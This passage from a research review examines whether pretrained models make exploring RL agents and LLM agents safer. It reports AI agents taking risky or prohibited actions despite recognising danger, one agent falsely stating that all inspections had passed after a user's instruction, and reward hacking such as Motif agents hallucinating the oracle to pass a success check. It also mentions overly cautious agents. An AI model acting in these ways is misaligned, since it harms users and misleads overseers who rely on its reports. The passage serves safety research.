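| All of these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 | 1.5 |

The last column divides the average number of deaths by the average number of states, which is a crude measure because a player can die many times in the same place. Still, it separates how much players explored from how dangerous their exploration was. People without any of the visual cues died about twelve times as often before finishing, but they also visited nine times as many states, so their deaths per state rose by only about a third. Knowledge seems to have protected the players mainly by shortening their search, since someone who recognises a key and a door has little reason to look anywhere else.

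A novelty-seeking agent would not get most of that benefit, because it has no reason to stop when it finds the door. What would carry over is the smaller effect, the drop in deaths per new state. (The figures for the hardest version are also uncertain. Many people gave up before finishing it, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.)

Players did worse with wrong expectations than with none. They took 6.1 minutes when spikes looked like ice cream and 4.3 minutes when everything was a plain block, a statistically significant difference. They also died somewhat more often in the ice cream version, though Dubey and colleagues only tested whether deaths differed significantly from the original game.

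Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with a prediction-error bonus on a smaller game to check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see. The agent took about as many steps with plain blocks, decoys or textured space as it did with the original drawings, because it had no prior expectations about things like spikes. It needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its type of neural network treats similar-looking things similarly from the start. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million.

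Knowledge can also end exploration too soon. In another small game, thirty people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random came across hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) cites these results as a reason to give artificial agents human common sense. Its method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), rewards an agent for doing things that a language model suggests.

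At each step, a program describes the agent's situation in words. The language model receives this description and a list of available actions, and it replies with several goals. ELLM deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. After the agent acts, a program describes what changed, and a smaller language model turns this description $c$ and each remaining goal $g_i$ into lists of numbers, $E(c)$ and $E(g_i)$. The reward is the similarity between the description and the closest goal,

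$$r=\max_i \frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_i)\rVert},$$

if this exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. An agent that has just cut down a tree earns a reward close to 1 if one of the goals was to chop a tree.

Deleting the achieved goals makes this a novelty reward, because the agent gets a reward for each goal only once per episode. Du and colleagues found the deletion essential. But the agent no longer gets a reward for reaching a new state unless the language model has already suggested it as a goal.

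The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and fight zombies. They added senseless actions, such as eating a zombie, to give the agents options that common sense would rule out. With no reward from the game, ELLM agents learned to unlock about 6 of its achievements per episode. Agents trained on RND or either of two other novelty rewards unlocked fewer than 3. An agent rewarded using the true list of sensible goals unlocked about 9.

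Du and colleagues judged 64.9% of the suggestions sensible and achievable, while 13.6% did not fit the situation, 16.4% violated common sense and 5.0% were impossible under the game's rules. Of the goals that agents earned rewards for, 66.5% were good, almost none were impossible or out of place, and 32.4% violated common sense. This is probably because an agent cannot earn a reward for building a house in a game without houses, but it can attempt something silly. The rewarded goals therefore excluded suggestions that the agent could not carry out, but still included bad ones that it could. They would rule out a harmful suggestion only if the agent lacked the means to follow it.

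The language model also steers the agents by what it leaves out. It never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agents had no reason to learn how. As one remedy, Du and colleagues propose adding a bonus like RND's to ELLM's reward. This would give agents a reason to learn skills the language model omits, but it would also bring back a reward for anything new, whether or not it does damage.

Their other test was Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. They used four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and asked a language model whether each object belonged in each place. The model correctly rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places, depending on the room, but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. During pretraining, ELLM agents tidied more successfully than the novelty-seeking agents in three of the four rooms. Their success was much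 higher in the two rooms where the model recognised more than 85% of the right places, so the benefit seems to depend on how accurate the model's prior knowledge of the particular setting is.

Both tests scored usefulness by counting achievements or tidied objects, so neither score would reflect a vase that the robot broke on the way. Du and colleagues give walking into lava as an example of a goal that common sense should rule out, and they expect ELLM's goals to cover earlier work in which language models sorted safe states from unsafe ones. Their expectation is reasonable, but Crafter was not a hard test of it, because they had increased the damage agents could do to enemies to make training easier.

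### Rewarding the events a language model prefers

Proposing goals requires the language model to identify everything worth doing in advance. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) instead used a model to judge events in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and every new game has a different map. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short message about what has happened, such as "The door opens."

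Klissarov and colleagues first collected messages from games that an existing agent had played at different stages of its training. They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which one was better, allowing it to choose neither. They then trained a much smaller network, the reward model, to give each message $o$ a score $r_\phi(o)$ that would reproduce these choices. The scores imply a probability that the first message is preferable to the second,

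$$P_\phi=\frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}+e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}.$$

If the first message scores one point higher, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$-q\log P_\phi-(1-q)\log(1-P_\phi),$$

where $q$ is 1 if Llama 2 chose the first message, 0 if it chose the second and 1/2 if it chose neither. The loss is smallest when $P_\phi$ equals $q$. Training therefore raises the score of a chosen message relative to the rejected one, and pulls the two scores together when Llama 2 chose neither.

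The agent doesn't receive the score directly. Its reward for a message $m$ is

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon]\;\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. Klissarov and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ at the median score, so the lower-scoring half of messages earns nothing, and they set $\beta$ to 3. If the first appearance counts as $N=1$, the second pays an eighth as much and the third a twenty-seventh.

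The result is a count-based bonus weighted by Llama 2's rating of each event. Both parts are needed. When the rating was not divided by the count, agents looped endlessly, trying to interact with armour and weapons that their action set did not let them use.

An agent trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself or with RND. Klissarov and colleagues also compared Motif and RND on tasks where the game gave a reward only for reaching a certain dungeon level. When the goal was the second level, Motif agents learned faster, but RND agents were eventually more successful. When the goal was the third or fourth level, RND agents never succeeded, while Motif agents made considerable progress even without the game's reward.

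Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's preferences, which favoured actions that tend to lead to discoveries, such as opening doors, finding hidden passages and descending stairs. RND rewards an agent once it has reached something unfamiliar, whereas Motif also rewards the step that makes the discovery possible. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents on the third-level task. This is evidence that prior knowledge helps an agent get further, which in NetHack also means more danger, because each new level has more challenging monsters.

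The knowledge also helped the agents live longer, but only when nothing else led them deeper. The agent trained on Motif's reward alone survived longer than the one trained on the score, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The score-trained agent rushed down into levels it was too weak for. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the two rewards, the agent fought better and collected more gold, but it went deeper and died sooner.

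A similar difference appeared in how often the agents killed the player's pet. The score-trained agent did so in 99.4% of games, and the agent trained on Motif's reward alone did so in 33.4%, with large variation between runs.

These comparisons are limited evidence about novelty-seeking. The score gives points for killing the pet, so an agent that ignores the score loses a strong incentive to kill it, whether or not it has learned that killing pets is bad. The survival comparison has the same weakness, because the score rewards going deeper. Testing whether Llama 2's knowledge made exploration safer would require comparing how long Motif agents and RND agents live and how often each kills the pet.

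The reward formula also gives a reason to doubt that Motif teaches agents to avoid harm. Messages about kicking the kitten were among the lowest-scoring, so the reward model had learned something like disapproval. But the threshold turns every low score into zero, so the agent gets the same reward for kicking the kitten as for any other event in the lower-scoring half. In the example of the ten commands, this would be like replacing $1-50p$ with a rule that gives 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a disaster. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards meaning to reduce noise. An agent can still learn to avoid death, because death ends its rewards, but harming somebody else does not end them.

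The disapproval also depended on the instructions. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting agent killed two and a half times as many monsters. The game's request to confirm an attack on the player's own little dog was among the messages that rose most in the ranking. (Combining Motif's reward with the game's reward had a stranger effect on another task, where the agent learned to satisfy the game's test for success without doing what the test was meant to check.)

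ELLM and Motif are also limited by their dependence on descriptions. If no caption or message mentions that something broke, the language model cannot take the damage into account.

### Deciding what is new and what is interesting

A pretrained model can be used to determine which states count as different, rather than to evaluate events. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam and colleagues (2022) compute novelty in the representation of a model trained on images and their captions. When RND runs on these features instead of the raw image, two views of the same chair count as nearly the same, while a chair on a table counts as new. This improved exploration in simulated 3D worlds. Du and colleagues object that such an agent may still spend its time on pointless variety, such as trying every arrangement of the furniture in a house.

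Pretrained knowledge could also make novelty-seeking more dangerous. A broken vase may differ from an intact one by only a few pixels, but the difference in meaning is large, so a semantic bonus could reward breaking the vase more than a pixel-based bonus would. This could happen without anyone designing it, because the features that stop an agent from staring at irrelevant details also make damage stand out.

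*OMNI* (2023) gives the pretrained model more control by letting it choose tasks. The method first finds tasks on which the agent is making learning progress, then uses a language model to judge which are interesting, given what the agent can already do. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) applies the same idea to states. The agent keeps an archive of states it has reached, and a pretrained model chooses which to return to, what to try there and which discoveries are worth saving. Both papers measured success by the tasks that agents learned or solved.

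Neither kind of judgement is about harm. People find accidents interesting, and a model trained on their writing may rate them as interesting too. *Intelligent Go-Explore* also needs a way to return to a saved state, which an irreversible accident makes impossible.

*SENSEI* (2025) derives an intrinsic reward from models that process images and text, and calls this a step towards "potentially safer exploration", since aimless interaction can cause damage. The deaths in Dubey and colleagues' game partly support this reasoning, because players who knew what they were looking at wandered less. But wandering less makes an agent safer only if the places it heads for are not more dangerous.

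In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the language model is the agent. It writes down a strategy before acting, and the method encourages variety by adding randomness to this step and asking for strategies unlike those already tried. This moves the search for novelty from actions to plans. The method is explicitly meant to help the agent solve tasks on which the original model fails even after many attempts.

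Other methods use a language model for advice that the agent can come to rely on less. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds a language model's hints to what a learning agent observes. The agent learns from its rewards to follow useful hints and ignore wrong ones. *SARAD* (2026) uses a language model in simulated driving to replace the random actions that agents usually take early in training, when they have learned the least, and relies on it less as training goes on. In both designs, though, reward eventually determines whether the agent keeps following the advice, so the agent could learn to ignore a warning about harm that the reward does not measure.

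### Experiments that count violations

Dubey and colleagues counted deaths during the search, but their players were human. A few experiments from 2026 measured damage or safety violations by artificial agents with pretrained guidance. The agents in the three projects below had no novelty drive, so the results show whether the guidance can recognise danger, but are only indirect evidence of whether it makes curiosity less dangerous.

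In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to switch connections in a simulated power grid with 36 substations. The basic agent explores by keeping its choices partly random. Every 200 training steps, a language model reviews actions from the agent's memory that had poor results. It uses information about overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages to suggest a different action. The simulator then carries out that action, and the agent learns from the outcome.

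The basic agent had an overloaded line in 2.5% of time steps, and the guided agent in 0.8%. Voltage violations fell from 7.1% to 1.4%. The guided agent had also been trained to avoid violations, which accounts for some of the difference. But when Zhang and colleagues combined the same safety training with an earlier form of language-model advice that did not explicitly consider safety, the figures were 1.5% for overloads and 3.7% for voltage violations. Advice that explicitly considers safety therefore seems to reduce violations more than advice that doesn't.

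A much simpler source of knowledge reduced overloads even further, to 0.5%. It is a rule that lists a few physically plausible corrections, simulates each for one step and picks the one that relieves the overload most. However, it had more voltage violations than the guided agent and earned only about half the reward. Both methods check proposed actions in a simulator, so a bad suggestion does no harm. An agent exploring a real grid would need to know how the grid will respond before switching anything.

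*SafeDojo* (2026) describes an attempt at such a check for robots. It trains a robot's policy inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would follow from each action, so much of the trial and error happens in generated video. On one level of a safety benchmark, its rate of safe successes was 8.25 percentage points above the best competing method's. On a second level, which the robot faced without further training, it was only competitive. Collisions in generated video do no damage, but if the world model wrongly shows a dangerous movement as harmless, the policy can learn to make that movement.

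The most revealing evidence comes from work on driving by Tetteh and Fleming, who revised their conclusions twice within a few months. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to warn an agent learning to drive. CLIP compared each frame with descriptions of good driving and of imminent crashes. They reported that CLIP could detect danger before a collision and that using it cut catastrophic episodes from 41% to 26% in medium traffic.

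Neither result held up in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026), which defines an episode as catastrophic if its collision costs exceed four times the permitted budget. In the heaviest traffic, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% without CLIP to 19.4% with it. In light traffic, it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. There was no clear change in medium traffic or in a different simulator.

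Even the improvement in heavy traffic is hard to interpret. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no recorded collisions but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP, so some cars may have avoided collisions by hardly driving. Two sets of agents trained separately with the same settings also differed by about 8 points, roughly two-thirds the size of the 12-point improvement. In a racing simulator, none of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision.

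The June paper also compared knowledge with novelty, but the comparison cannot settle which is the better guide to danger. Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP's danger score with RND's measure of novelty, treating unfamiliar states as dangerous, and the resulting agents exceeded the collision budget in every run. But the September paper describes the comparison as unmatched and finds that the danger term had almost no influence on training with either signal.

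In October, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined what CLIP had been responding to. Tetteh and Fleming studied 130 collisions in recordings of racing agents that had never received CLIP's score, so the score could not have affected their driving. This time, when they compared the collisions with matched moments without one, they did find a change: CLIP's confidence dropped about 20 steps before impact.

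However, the drop was large when obstacles were far away and small or absent when they were near, the opposite of what an obstacle detector should produce. Negating the captions about safe driving left the signal almost unchanged, but replacing the captions with descriptions of unrelated scenes reversed it. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how much the view resembled a racing car on a track. A car that has turned askew no longer gives that view and is also more likely to hit something.

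They then trained new driving agents with the confidence value fixed at a constant, so that it carried no information about the current frame. These agents had about as few catastrophes as agents given the real value. A drop in catastrophes therefore doesn't by itself show that a pretrained model detected the danger.

An estimate of harm could help the agent choose among its ten commands only if it differed between the fatal command and the others. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images and can match a picture of a crash to the word, but the score Tetteh and Fleming extracted from it barely distinguished the fatal command from the rest. CLIP is small and old by 2026 standards, and their results depended on the captions, the camera angle and the simulator, so a stronger model might do much better. But its designers would have to test the estimate against actual hazards, because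 lower accident rates alone would not show whether it worked.

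## Whether agents act on what they know about danger

The score that Tetteh and Fleming took from CLIP hardly changed in response to hazards on the track. Language models usually do much better when asked about a danger in words, but this protects an exploring agent only if the model knows that a kind of action is harmful, recognises that its next action is of that kind, and then refrains. For example, an agent that has read the manual for its ten commands still has to notice, in the middle of a job, that the next command is the fatal one, and not run it.

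### One danger, three tests

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested agents' knowledge of risks, recognition of them and restraint on the same scenarios. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools' responses, so a mistaken bank transfer moves no real money. Several agents worked through the tasks, producing 934 records, and Tang and colleagues kept the 328 distinct ones that contained a risky action.

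Each record became three tests. In the knowledge test, the model said whether a situation was risky after reading a short summary, such as that a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the recognition test, it judged the full record, including the user's instructions and every tool call. In the restraint test, it received the record up to just before the risky action and had to continue from there. A separate language model scored the continuation from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning almost no chance of harm, counted as a pass.

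| Model | Knowledge | Recognition | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
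| Average | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

On average, in at least 65% of the scenarios, a model recognised the danger in someone else's record but did not act safely itself.

The knowledge scores are weaker evidence than they look, because every record contained a risky action. A model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100% on both knowledge and recognition. The restraint scores probably make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which some agent had already taken a risky action. Neither problem explains why the same models were so much worse at avoiding risky actions than at identifying them.

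### Where recognition fails

Concrete details can hide a danger that is obvious in a summary. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent was about to share financial data, and a model reviewing the action flagged the date range as a concern. When the reviewer also received an abstract description of the situation, it identified that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

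A harmless case can also make a harmful one look familiar. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents queues of ten items to process, such as files to delete. The seventh item is off limits, for example because the file is under a legal hold, but the task prompt does not state that rule. In one version of the queue, the third item looks like the seventh, but the agent is allowed to act on it. After correctly acting on the third item, agents were more likely to act on the seventh. This is a problem for any agent that generalises from cases, because similarity can lead it to apply an old permission to a new command as well as an old warning.

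Some chains of actions cause harm although no single step looks alarming. In an invented example, an agent is holding private data. At each step it has a 10% chance of leaking the data, a 10% chance of finishing safely and an 80% chance of carrying on. A reviewer who considers one step at a time sees a risk of 10%. But the chance $h$ of an eventual leak satisfies

$$h=0.1+0.8h,$$

so it is 50%. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses this kind of model, called an absorbing Markov chain, to predict violations by language-model agents. Its monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with 3.7 steps of warning. Some types of task had points of no return, and tasks involving communication or data handling drifted into violations more than technical ones did.

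Other hazards are absent from the description the model receives. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests agents on small puzzles with hidden penalties. In one, the agent can misbehave when its supervisor is away. Agents that had only the task description reached a true score of 17, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Agents that reflected on a one-bit danger signal over several attempts reached 41. They benefited from experience of the particular environment, which pretraining was supposed to make less necessary. Reflecting on reward alone could make agents less safe. In a boat-racing puzzle, the model first chose a safe route, but after reflecting on reward, it learned to exploit the reward instead.

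An unfamiliar tool raises a different problem, because the agent may misjudge what the tool will do. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose models control robot arms. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, did some of their harm through unstable movement rather than unsafe decisions. Both hit the tabletop, and in simulation Luna collided with people. A model can know that robots should not hit people and still be unable to predict where its own arm will go.

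For some hazards, nobody can ethically or practically collect data. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes generating examples of these hazards artificially and having the robot detect when a situation is unfamiliar, so that it can stop or hand control to a person.

### Recognising the danger and acting anyway

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares what models say with what they do under the same rules. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules, but when it had tools, it attempted or completed prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because developers do most safety training in conversations, where the model produces words rather than actions, but they leave the cause open.

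They also used this gap to make agents safer. If a model judges actions better than it chooses them, a second copy of it can criticise each proposed action before the agent carries it out. This verifier also receives an abstract summary of the details, since models recognise risks better in that form. Across eight models, the average pass rate for restraint was 14.0% with no safety instructions, 45.3% with safety guidelines in the prompt, and 69.3% with the verifier and summaries. The verifier had no knowledge that the agent lacked, so the improvement came from having the model judge each action separately before acting. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.72 with no safety instructions to about 1.2 with either remedy. Still, nearly a third of the continuations failed even with the verifier, and for Llama 3.1 70B more than half did.

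A simpler remedy is to let the agent stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on all 144 ToolEmu tasks with three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting. The second allowed agents to quit whenever they wanted. The third required them to quit if, for example, they could not rule out bad consequences for any available action, unless they could safely learn more first.

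Merely permitting agents to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a 3-point scale, and helpfulness fell by 0.007. Telling them when they must quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These averages conceal large differences, as four of the models show:

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, standard prompt | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit |
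|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with permission to quit notices the ambiguity, reasons that being helpful means completing the task, and sends the money to the first address. An agent told when it must quit points out that the transfer is irreversible and asks which address to use. Both agents recognise the problem, so the instruction affects only whether they act on it.

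Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and was almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues think this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. ToolEmu's tasks also favour quitting, because their instructions deliberately leave out something the agent needs to know. The same prompt might reduce helpfulness more on routine work. It might reduce it further still for an agent that explores, because agents are least able to rule out the consequences of truly unfamiliar actions.

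### Screening an agent while it explores

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used screens, or shields, which check an agent's chosen action and block or replace it if it is unsafe. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a test of a perfect screen in a simple game where moving too fast brings a large penalty. After 400,000 actions, an agent without the screen was performing nearly as well as one with it, but its total return was about five times worse. Most of the screen's benefit came early, while the agent still knew little.

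Identifying which actions to block is difficult. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields often need additional knowledge, such as a model of the environment or an external supervisor. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person supervised agents as they learned Atari games, an approach that has serious scaling problems. A pretrained model could supervise agents with less human labor.

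The closest thing to a test of this idea during open-ended exploration is *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), which sent 53 robots through offices, kitchens and cafeterias over seven months to collect data that was as varied as possible. One model described what the robot saw, and a language model proposed tasks, then screened them against a list of safety rules and the robot's abilities. The researchers checked a sample of 259 ordinary proposals. They also set up scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and varied whether the prompt for proposing tasks asked for unsafe ones, gave no rules or included the rules. "Unsuitable" means unsafe or impossible for the robot, and the numbers of acceptable tasks blocked were calculated from the counts before and after screening.

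| Source of the proposals | Unsuitable tasks blocked | Acceptable tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 17 of 31 | 28 of 228 |
| Difficult scenes, prompt asking for unsafe tasks | 34 of 36 | 0 of 13 |
| Difficult scenes, prompt without rules | 35 of 41 | 1 of 9 |
| Difficult scenes, prompt with the safety rules | 10 of 15 | 10 of 35 |

The screen worked best when the proposals were flagrantly bad. When the proposals already followed the rules, it blocked as many acceptable tasks as unsuitable ones. It also needed to be given the rules itself. When its screening prompt left them out, the same language model blocked only 12 of the 41 unsuitable tasks among the proposals made without rules, although it presumably knew just as much about the danger of knives.

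In ordinary operation, all 14 unsuitable tasks that got past the screen were meant for robots under human remote control, and the operators refused to carry them out. Ahn and colleagues attribute these errors to their requirement that tasks for those robots stay highly diverse. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence that pressure for variety can produce proposals that a pretrained screen fails to stop. However, the robots did not learn from a novelty reward, and the 14 cases were bad proposals, not accidents.

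There is less evidence on agents that learn by reinforcement while a pretrained model screens their actions. In *SARAD*, a small language model predicts whether the next driving manoeuvre will cause a collision, and fixed safety rules take over if the risk is high. The model also learned from 20,000 examples taken just before simulated crashes and 20,000 from safe moments, so it did not rely on pretraining alone. Episodes, which ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, averaged 21.6 seconds for the ordinary learner, 22.7 for the full system and 22.5 when a conventional statistical predictor did the screening. *SARAD* reports neither collision counts nor how many harmless manoeuvres the screen overrode.

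*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) measures collisions with and without a safety filter, though for robots that already have a policy rather than agents exploring from scratch. Filters that follow safety instructions in ordinary language reduced the collision rate, but the image-based versions still allowed many collisions when the robot was grabbing or wiping.

Other methods use the model's judgement during training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model's safety scores to teach a robot's policy which situations it can still recover from. The policy learns to recover instead of pursuing reward when it is near an unsafe state. Compared with an earlier method, SafeVLA, this reduced cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13. Rewards written by a language model have worked less well. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), two driving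 agents trained on such rewards had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930, and the rates stayed high throughout training.

A screen may also prevent the agent from learning restraint. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents on a snake game, some with a shield that blocked actions based on formal calculations and one without. When the researchers removed the shield, the agent trained without it did better than all the others, even though some of them had lost 100 points for every blocked action. An agent that explores with a screen may therefore need to keep it.

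Agents can also be too cautious. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), small language models drove simulated cars by themselves. They often avoided collisions by slowing down or doing nothing, even though they were told to drive fast whenever it was safe. An explorer that behaved this way would be harmless but would discover very little.

### Whether stronger models do better

General ability did not predict restraint among the models that Tang and colleagues tested. The gap between a model's recognition and restraint had a correlation of −0.06 with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, passed 15.6% of the restraint tests. When the prompt included safety guidelines, it passed 69.2%, the highest score of the eight models. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly when something prompted the model to reason about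 safety.

Newer models have done better, but they still don't reliably act on what they know about danger. GPT-5 had by far the highest safety score in Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment when quitting wasn't mentioned, but it scored only 1.78 out of 3. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated work situations while an automated user pressed them to continue. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%. Haiku is a smaller model than Sonnet, which suggests that safety training matters at least as much as general ability.

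Agents did worst when the context was misleading (77.9% unsafe) and when they had to stay reliable through many steps (71.5%). In one run, a summary wrongly claimed that a building had passed all its inspections. The agent checked the original records and found that the fire inspection was still pending. After the user told it not to reopen the review, the agent closed the permit and stated that every inspection had passed. An explicit safety warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, but Jia and colleagues found that it helped least against misleading context and similar problems.

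In the most recent study, Zhu and colleagues tested models from the autumn of 2026 on household hazards. They counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual damage. Their safeguard, LEASH, adds written safety rules and a separate model that reviews the task, each action and certain irreversible operations, such as opening the gripper or pouring.

| Model | Harm in simulation, without LEASH | Harm in simulation, with LEASH | Harmful runs on a real robot, without LEASH | Harmful runs on a real robot, with LEASH |
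|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, though both models very likely knew these actions were dangerous. All the models did poorly on tasks that required planning around an unmentioned hazard, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they rarely plan for safety without explicit rules. The safeguard increased the share of tasks completed safely, and the stronger models benefited from it most reliably. But there are too few real-robot results to show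 that the danger is gone. A robot that causes harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without causing any. The four better models also failed at handing a person a knife and at moving a cleaver around someone's hand, with or without LEASH.

The agents tested by Tang, Bonagiri, Jia, Zhu and their colleagues all worked on assigned tasks, and none was rewarded for novelty. An agent that declines an assigned task can move on to the next one. But under a count-based bonus, a state the agent declines to enter keeps its full bonus while the bonuses for other states shrink as the agent visits them, so the forbidden state becomes relatively more attractive the longer the agent explores.

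## How prior knowledge can lead an agent to harmful states that blind search would miss

In the example of the ten commands, the fatal one is a single step away, so an agent without knowledge soon runs it. Other harmful outcomes require a long sequence of actions, which an agent choosing at random will almost never complete. Ignorance then protects the agent from harm for the same reason that it keeps the agent from a distant reward. Suppose the harm lies at the end of a sequence like the twenty moves that a random player completes about once in a trillion attempts. If prior knowledge raises the chance of each correct move from 25% to 80%, the probability becomes

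$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.012,$$

or about once in 87 attempts.

An agent can reach a harmful state without aiming for it if its prior knowledge favours each step for some other reason, for example because similar steps usually lead somewhere useful. A model that predicted where the whole sequence was heading could flag the harm, but one that evaluates events one at a time may miss it.

### Hallucinating the goal

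One example comes from Motif, which rewards agents in NetHack for events that Llama 2 prefers. In the oracle task, agents get a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives in one branch of the dungeon, below the fifth level. According to Klissarov and colleagues, nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

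However, the agents almost never went past the first level. They had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse is hallucinogenic. An agent would kill the mold and immediately eat it, which made other monsters look like characters from elsewhere in the game. It then looked for a monster and stayed near it without fighting, even if attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The success check only tested whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it counted the task as complete.

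Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues also tried RND, two other novelty bonuses, and a version of Motif that gave every message equal value, and none made meaningful progress on the task. The last comparison is the most informative because agents trained with that version still had a count-based bonus for messages and lacked only Llama 2's preferences.

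Llama 2 probably favoured several steps of the trick by coincidence rather than by design, since it only compared short messages two at a time. Messages about killing monsters and the game's questions about whether to eat a corpse were among those with the highest scores. Motif's reward also taught agents to stay alive, which the trick requires. Once an agent had hallucinated the oracle by accident, the task reward would have reinforced whatever it had just done. With the weights that Klissarov and colleagues used, one success earned as much reward as 5,000 first-time messages that scored one standard deviation above average.

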